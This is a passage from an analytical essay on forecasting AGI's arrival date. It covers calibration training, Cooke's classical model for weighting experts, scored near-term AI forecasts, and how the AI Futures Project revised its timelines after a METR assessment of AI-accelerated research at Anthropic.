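Choosing good forecasters mattered more than training average ones. In the second year, people who worked alone scored 0.46 without training and 0.42 with it in the first week of a question. Superforecasters, the top 2% from the first year, scored 0.25. They worked together in elite teams and updated their forecasts far more often, so talent doesn't explain the whole gap. But they didn't fall back towards the average, as they would have if their first-year results had been just luck.

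### From three months to thirty years

The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. No trial seems to have tested calibration training on forecasts that take decades to resolve.

The tournament's results suggest some caution about longer horizons. Forecasters who said they were 100% sure were right only about 70% of the time during the first fifth of a question's life, compared with about 90% during the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues note that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors are also well calibrated, and that all of them repeatedly get clear feedback. People who forecast AGI dates don't get that kind of feedback.

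In *Training for Calibration* (1980), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions each, with detailed feedback. Almost all the improvement in calibration came after the first round of feedback. This improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

Practice on trivia questions can probably teach people to stop saying 99% when they should say 85%, because that mistake is much the same on any subject. It is less clear that it can teach them how wide a range to give for AGI's arrival date. The right width depends on how often technologies stall and for how long, which questions about the lengths of rivers don't teach.

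### What training could do to AGI dates

Suppose two experts give median dates of 2033 and 2055, with 90% ranges of 2029–2040 and 2045–2070. Training persuades them that they were overconfident, and they widen the ranges to 2028–2060 and 2033–2110. The ranges now overlap by 27 years and each includes the other expert's median, but the medians are still 22 years apart. Such training widens the pooled forecast and reduces the share of its variance that comes from disagreement. If the three hypothetical experts in the earlier variance example had widened their standard deviations from 5 years to 10, disagreement would have fallen from 73% of the variance to 40% without any change in their medians.

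The raw answers to the ESPAI survey suggest that many AI researchers could use this training. Adamczewski reports that at least 15% of those who gave probabilities for the full automation of labor saw zero chance of it within 50 years. When asked how likely it was that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2073, more than a quarter said 100%. Some of these people may have had good reasons for their certainty, but the tournament's results for forecasts of 100% are grounds to doubt that all of them did.

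Training in base rates, the most useful part of the course, might push experts further apart. Trainers can teach people to pick a class of similar cases, but forecasters disagree about which cases resemble AGI. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the worried experts already reasoned from past cases but chose different ones.

Training can't settle a definition either. An expert who thinks AGI must be able to do plumbing will learn to give a better range for an event other than the one in the question. Training could, however, make each expert's own answers consistent. If experts practised giving both a year and a probability until the two agreed, the 17-year gap between ESPAI's two answer formats might shrink. Forecasting practice alone doesn't do this, since the XPT's participants still contradicted themselves after four months.

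Some AI projects have begun to train their experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes giving experts forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises before a structured elicitation, then having superforecasters question them about their reasons. But a workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), still calls calibration against real outcomes "a key unresolved challenge".

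### Cooke's classical model

An analyst can test experts and give more weight to those who do well, instead of trying to improve every expert. The best-known procedure is the "classical model" of the mathematician Roger Cooke, which analysts have used for nuclear safety, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. Experts answer the questions of interest and some seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. They give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each question.

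These quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest. The analyst counts where the true values fell and measures how far the observed shares s are from the expected shares p:

I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

This quantity, the relative information, is zero when the shares match exactly. The analyst multiplies it by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions, and compares the result to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

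Suppose there are 20 seed questions. If the true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across an expert's four bins, the shares are exactly right and the score is 1. If they fall 6, 4, 4 and 6, twelve of the 20 values lie outside ranges that should have missed only two. The relative information is then

2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.45) ≈ 0.75

The test statistic is 2 × 20 × 0.75, or about 30, and the score is about 0.000001.

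A second score, for information, is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one that covers everybody's answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 as the three quantiles scores 0.55, while one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, so halving the range roughly doubles the information. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off, and averages the remaining distributions. Here are three invented experts whose ranges are equally wide on every seed:

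| Expert | True values in the four bins | Calibration | 90% range | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 30–70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 44% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 40–60 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 56% |
| C | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.000001 | 40–60 | 1.15 | 0.000002 | Almost none |

B scores higher than A because B is nearly as well calibrated and gives ranges half as wide. C's ranges are as narrow as B's, but C's calibration score is too low for any realistic narrowness to make up for it.

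Small differences in calibration mean very little, though. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that with ten seeds nobody can score above 0.83, because ten true values can't be split into exactly the right shares. They also construct an expert whose score falls from 0.83 to 0.39 because four medians are exactly right, which puts those answers in the wrong bins. They advise treating the score as a rough pass-or-fail test. But the weights use the exact scores, so B could overtake A or fall behind because of a difference that Hanea and Nane would tell the analyst to ignore.

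### Whether the weights beat a plain average

An analyst can almost never check the weights on the questions of interest, because the answers are usually not yet known. So researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of them.

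Performance weights outscored equal weights because they produced narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The comparison also used Cooke's own measure, the product of calibration and information, which performance weights are designed to maximise. These results give someone who cares only about calibration no reason to give up equal weights.

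The gain in the accuracy of single best guesses is also modest. Cooke and colleagues found that a plain average of the experts' medians typically missed the truth by 1.65 times as much as the median of the performance-weighted pool, and by 1.46 times as much as the median of an equally weighted pool. The weights themselves therefore reduced the typical error by only about 12%. Most of the improvement came from asking for full ranges and averaging probabilities, which requires no seed questions.

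When experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, averaging their probabilities keeps both early and late dates as possibilities, whereas averaging the end points of their ranges can produce a period that neither expert considers likely. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 2028–2034 and another's is 2070–2100, averaging the end points gives 2049–2067, which is outside both ranges.

Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. Colson and Cooke recount that Robert Clemen found performance weights ahead in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. These tests removed one seed at a time, which Cooke thinks is unfair to performance weights. If an expert did badly on the removed seed, removing it raises that expert's weight just when the pool has to predict that seed. His complaint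 is reasonable, but he devised the method and co-wrote both favourable reviews, so a large test by someone else would be useful.

Other critics doubt that anyone can build a valid measure of expertise for weighting experts. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replied that two of them had ignored the public data on how experts perform. Those data show real differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, to see what panels would look like if experts differed only by luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, while luck alone would produce two or three such cases. About three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level, so equal weighting gives most of the weight to people whose ranges were poorly calibrated by this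 test.

The weights can still be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the questions to set the weights. Eight experts got some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. If a panel on AGI behaved like this, dropping three seed questions could move its headline date by decades. Cooke and colleagues accept that their evidence supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

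### Whether near-term AI milestones can serve as seeds

The obvious objection to using Cooke's model for AGI is that no forecast of its arrival date has come true, so no expert has a track record on that question. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. These milestones could also serve as seed questions. For example, experts could give quantiles for the length of software task that AI will be able to complete a year from now, or for the cost of the largest training run.

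These would be quite good seeds by the standards of the classical model. Hanea and Nane consider the most desirable seeds to be questions from the same field whose answers will be known shortly after the elicitation. In one of their examples, the question of interest is the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030, and the seeds are the shares for recent years, which an official report will publish a month later. Analysts have also used the method for sea-level rise, another question whose answer they can't wait for.

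But Hanea and Nane also say there is no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other. They want the seeds to take exactly the same form as the question of interest, which for AGI means asking for dates. But if an analyst asks for the dates of 20 milestones and scores the answers three years later, only the milestones that AI has already reached will have dates. These are the ones that came early, so experts who expected slow progress will look worse than they would on the full list. Asking what value a quantity will have on a fixed day avoids this bias, but then the seeds no longer have the same form as the AGI question.

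AI milestones also tend to be correlated. If a new training method in 2027 raises scores on 20 tests at once, the results may all land above a cautious expert's 95% quantiles. The chi-square test would count these as 20 separate mistakes, even though a single development caused them all. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the limit to about seven.

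A simple correction replaces the number of seeds with the equivalent number of independent seeds. If the 20 seeds in the earlier example are equivalent to only ten independent ones, expert C's score rises from 0.000001 to about 0.002. C still fails, but the correction often changes the weights too. It can't change whether progress was faster or slower than expected over the period the seeds cover, so experts who always expect fast progress will get most of the weight after two fast years and lose it after two slow ones.

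The worst difficulty may be that people who disagree about AGI often agree about the next few years, as they did in the XPT. If an expert who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2070 give nearly the same quantiles for 2027, their scores will be nearly the same too, and any difference will be mostly noise. Leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years, as Sarma and colleagues note, and after that everyone can predict the score.

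Near-term milestones are more useful for finding experts whose ranges are far too narrow than for choosing between AGI forecasts of 2030 and 2070. If more than half of next year's results fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that is a good reason to widen the expert's range for AGI, whatever its median.

Researchers can test whether short-term skill predicts longer-term skill. LEAP already collects 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles from the same people on many AI questions, so if a forecaster is well calibrated, about a quarter of the results should fall in each of the four ranges those quantiles define. The Forecasting Research Institute could weight the panel by its one-year forecasts and check whether this improves the three-year and then the five-year forecasts. If the weights no longer help by the fifth year, there would be little point in using them for 2050. In the meantime, an analyst who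 weights experts on AGI should publish the equally weighted forecast next to the weighted one, and report how far the date moves when any single seed question is left out.

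## What AI forecasts that can already be scored show

Many forecasts of near-term AI events have come due since 2022, though a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050 can't be scored yet. A few events that experts placed decades away have also already happened. Forecasters mostly underestimated the speed of progress, especially in mathematics and coding. It is harder to say whether this makes an early date for AGI more likely, because people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late often made similar predictions about the next year or two.

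Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 volunteers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, by several kinds of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a LEAP survey from late 2025. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives summary figures for the XPT's AI questions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

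| Question | Who | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress by mid-2025 | XPT superforecasters; XPT experts | 2022 | 9.7%; 24.6% (average chance given to what happened) | Happened | Longterm Wiki |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest's volunteers | Turn of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 = human expert), end of 2025 | The same | Turn of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Epoch AI |
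| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software), end of 2025 | The same | Turn of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | The same | Turn of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | The same | Turn of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | The same | Turn of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | Epoch AI |
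| Americans who call technology the country's top problem, end of 2025 | The same | Turn of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | AI researchers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | LEAP's experts | 2025 | 60% | Yes, in 2026 | Murphy and colleagues |
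| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | LEAP's experts | 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Murphy and colleagues; Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (coding), 2026 | LEAP's experts | Late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
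| Speed of progress in 2025, compared with *AI 2027* | The scenario's authors | April 2025 | 100% | About 65% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| Large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters | 2025 | None | None | Todd |

AI Digest's volunteers were about as bullish on AI as any group of forecasters. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, yet their median forecast for revenue was little more than half the true figure. This was partly because the questionnaire gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, when the right figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even from $6.4 billion, a tripling of revenue, the top of the range that many respondents gave, would have reached only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

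The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast before the announcement was around 30% too low and the median after it was around 10% too high, so the errors cancelled out in the combined figure.

The volunteers also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' average Brier score is about 0.52, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to say much about skill.

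Most forecasters were right to expect little change in the wider economy. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. There may still be smaller effects. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a finding that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts, with AI as one possible cause.

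Errors in older forecasts are less one-sided. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, measures of research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited the 32 milestones in the 2016 ESPAI survey and judged the experts' forecasts "just right" overall. So the tendency to underestimate progress is strongest for benchmark scores and for the period since 2024.

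### Whether the outcomes match the questions

Benchmarks change between the forecast and the outcome, and two results with the same name may not be comparable. FrontierMath is a mild case. OpenAI itself measured the 25% for o3, while Epoch AI measured 18.7%, and the 40.7% for the end of 2025 is on Epoch's stricter basis. Epoch has also revised the benchmark's hardest tier since LEAP's experts made their forecast. Even so, their forecast of 75% by 2030 was too low, since QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a score of 97.6% on the revised hardest tier.

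Forecasts about LiveCodeBench Pro are harder to score because its organisers keep replacing the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set for the third quarter of 2025, matching the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, presumably on another set. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the hard subset had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. On a set of 15, a model that can solve a quarter of such problems will often score 10 percentage points higher or lower by chance. The forecasting question counts the best score on any set, so chance tends to raise the result. The experts were too cautious, but by less than the percentages suggest.

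For the length of software tasks, METR's measurements changed version in January 2026. As *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the pace of progress rose. LEAP's panelists answered in April and May, so they were forecasting the new version. METR published the result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, and a few panelists may have seen it. The question stays open until the end of December, but the experts' 3.4 hours already looks too low. (METR's figure of up to 27 hours from November is not the answer to this question, because it is for tasks that AI completes half the time, and it comes from a new and harder set.)

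OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model on five of the seven tasks. Revenue figures also depend on how sales are counted. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) reports that a widely quoted figure counted sales through partners in full. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that they had passed $100 billion by July. A difference that small could be due to the accounting.

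The mathematics outcome is the clearest. Todd dates AI's first solution of a Millennium Prize Problem to September 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude. The volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). LEAP's panelists had disagreed about what counts as "substantially assisting", but this proof qualifies under any interpretation of the phrase.

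### What one outcome says about a probability

A single outcome can't prove a probability wrong unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and it did. The early date should surprise them, because spreading their 60% evenly over the 15 years gives each year a 4% chance, and most of them probably expected the later years to be more likely. The ESPAI researchers' median was 30 years away, so an even spread would give the first two years about 3%.

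Outcomes are more useful for comparing forecasters. If A and B both gave probabilities for something that then happened, a neutral observer should update like this:

new odds on A = old odds on A × (A's probability / B's probability)

In the XPT, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. If we treat these averages as forecasts of a single event, the experts' probability was about 2.5 times the superforecasters'. An observer who had trusted the two groups equally about AI should now put about 72% on the experts having the more accurate view. This is a modest shift from 50%, and the experts also thought the outcomes unlikely.

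The Forecasting Research Institute lists three benchmarks on which both groups expected too little progress: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). These results are not independent, because the same few models produced all three and did well for the same reasons. If they were independent, with the same ratio on each, the odds would be 2.5³, or about 16 to 1. If instead both groups thought AI would either pass all three tests or fail all three, depending on whether progress was fast, the second and third results would add nothing to the first, and the odds would stay at 2.5 to 1. The actual odds are somewhere between these two figures, probably nearer the low end.

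Much of the table has this problem. Todd recalls that early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend held, which explains much of what happened on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's software tasks, and probably contributed to the mathematics results too, so a forecaster who guessed right about the trend gets credit in all of those rows.

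Shared outcomes also limit how much AI Digest's survey shows about calibration. About a third of the volunteers gave 80% ranges as well as best guesses. Across seven questions, an average of 77% of the ranges contained the true value, from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-Bench Verified. The average is close to the 80% expected with good calibration, but the several hundred ranges amount to only seven tests, because all the ranges for a question were scored against the same result. If a single model had done much better on RE-Bench, for example, most of the 149 ranges for that question would have missed.

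### Whether accuracy so far favours early dates

Epoch AI split AI Digest's volunteers into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later, then compared their scores on the benchmark questions. The later group did slightly better, with a mean score of +0.059 against −0.014 for the early group. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would still occur 39% of the time by chance.

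The comparison covers a narrow range of opinion. Since 90% of the volunteers expected HLMI by 2040, the "late" group mostly gave dates in the 2030s, which would be early in most surveys. The result is evidence that one year of benchmarks couldn't distinguish between forecasts of 2028 and 2035, but it has little bearing on forecasts of 2060.

The early group did tend to forecast higher benchmark scores, but Epoch's explanation for the tie is that people can also forecast a late date because they doubt, as Ege Erdil does, that benchmarks measure much of what matters. RE-Bench's tasks, for example, are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many parallel projects and millions of lines of code. Two people could both have forecast a score of 1.13 and still disagree about whether it means that AI will soon automate research or means almost nothing.

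The XPT's experts dated AGI about 20 years earlier than its superforecasters, yet the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate on resolved questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that those questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, and skill at forecasting solar power has little to do with forecasting AGI. On the AI questions, the experts did better, though both groups expected slower progress than occurred.

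Todd makes the strongest case that forecasters who expected faster progress have been more accurate. In Todd's review, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. *AI 2027*, which gave some of the earliest dates, was one of the most accurate forecasts, but even it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

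Nobody knows whether that factor holds over longer periods. If it does, the "one to four years" that company heads gave for AGI in early 2026 becomes one to twelve years, or 2027 to 2038.

Todd's ranking and Epoch's tie are compatible, because Todd compares groups across the whole range of opinion and Epoch compares people near one end of it. The ranking's weakness is that it rests on 18 months of fast progress, which makes anyone who always forecasts fast progress look more accurate than they are. Todd, who was among those forecasting faster progress, admits to giving a Millennium Prize Problem only a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027.

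The record weakens some arguments for a late AGI date more than others. Someone who expected AGI around 2060 because they thought AI wouldn't do original mathematics until the 2050s has lost their main reason for that date. The record is much weaker evidence against a 2060 date based on the belief that test scores don't translate into useful work, because GDP and employment are close to what that belief would predict. Revenue is some evidence against both views, since customers have paid for AI far sooner than even enthusiasts expected.

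The mathematics result also shows that experts judged the order of events poorly. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents put the solving of famous open problems slightly later than HLMI, but AI has now solved such a problem and still can't do every task. The fact that this milestone came 28 years early is therefore not a reason to move the HLMI date forward by 28 years. The scores are still evidence for dates somewhat earlier than the medians of the big panels, but they don't help much in choosing between 2028 and 2035.

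### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts in public, so one can see which evidence moved them. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Then the forecasts turned round:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
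| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Not stated |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. This is an easier milestone than Superhuman AI Researcher, so the change between April and November was larger than it appears in the table.

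Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the April revision. METR had switched to the new version of its software tasks, new models had continued the fast trend, and both forecasters had shortened their estimate of how long the task length takes to double, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. So perhaps a third of his 18-month revision came from lowering the required task length, which was a judgement rather than a measurement.

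At that point the group thought events were running behind its scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo had estimated that measurable quantities progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025, and later revised this to about 75%. They got the 65% by first averaging within each category of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% from the start. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the group's own estimate, AI was speeding up research by only 17% of the amount the scenario had predicted. The forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario.

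In August Lifland and colleagues moved their dates slightly earlier again and estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some parts of the scenario hadn't happened, such as China's government merging the country's AI projects, and its biggest error was about public concern. They now estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive in three ways, based on task length, on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo became more confident when he noticed that all three gave almost the same date.

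Less than three months later, they had to revise sharply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up AI development at the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examined internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

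From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (80% of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7.) Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive in their model, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. The speed-up was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, on roughly the measure that had lagged furthest behind in February.

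Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 4% likely happen about once in 25 times, so one surprise doesn't prove that a model is flawed. But the group's dates depended most on this quantity, and the three methods had agreed in August with no sign that the forecast might miss, though the same people had chosen the inputs to all three.

For their new forecasts, a Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, they tried several simple methods besides their main model:

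- Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the main model that match the 1.7 gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match a slower speed-up in May.

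These methods share much of their evidence, including METR's report and Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, as was also true in August.

The report leaves a lot of room for doubt. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Applying the same 80% to 1.4 gives about 1.3 instead of 1.7, which would have been a much smaller surprise. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI has always improved fastest.

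Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, and that employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. They also say they reached no firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong. Their dates assume no deliberate slowdown, although they call for a pause or a slower pace. If people take that advice, the dates will be wrong for a reason unrelated to the forecasters' skill.

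Mowshowitz thinks the change was in the right direction but overdue, since AI companies had already been describing this pace. He also worries that some people are now overreacting. When growth is exponential, a small difference in how fast it accelerates moves the forecast date a lot. The group's revisions fit this pattern, as its medians moved later by more than two years and then earlier by about as much within 20 months.

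### Whether people with late dates have moved

The big panels had not published new AGI dates by early December 2026. LEAP's median of 2050 comes from a survey that closed on 11 May, six months before METR's report, and the newest ESPAI answers date from December 2024. Nobody has asked the panelists about this autumn's evidence, so their late dates don't show that they rejected it.

LEAP's panelists appear to have already been raising their forecasts. In summer 2025, the superforecasters most commonly expected AI to matter about as much as credit cards by 2040. By spring 2026, they most commonly expected it to matter as much as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the superforecasters, whom Todd considers the slowest group over the past 18 months, expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

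Some people have changed their forecasts since METR's report. Mowshowitz lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, but also devotes a section to the many people who remain sceptical. LEAP could provide better evidence by asking the same panelists the same AGI question again. If their median stays near 2050 even though AI passed their 2030 forecast for FrontierMath four years early, their AGI dates probably never depended much on benchmarks, and the institute should ask what they do depend on.
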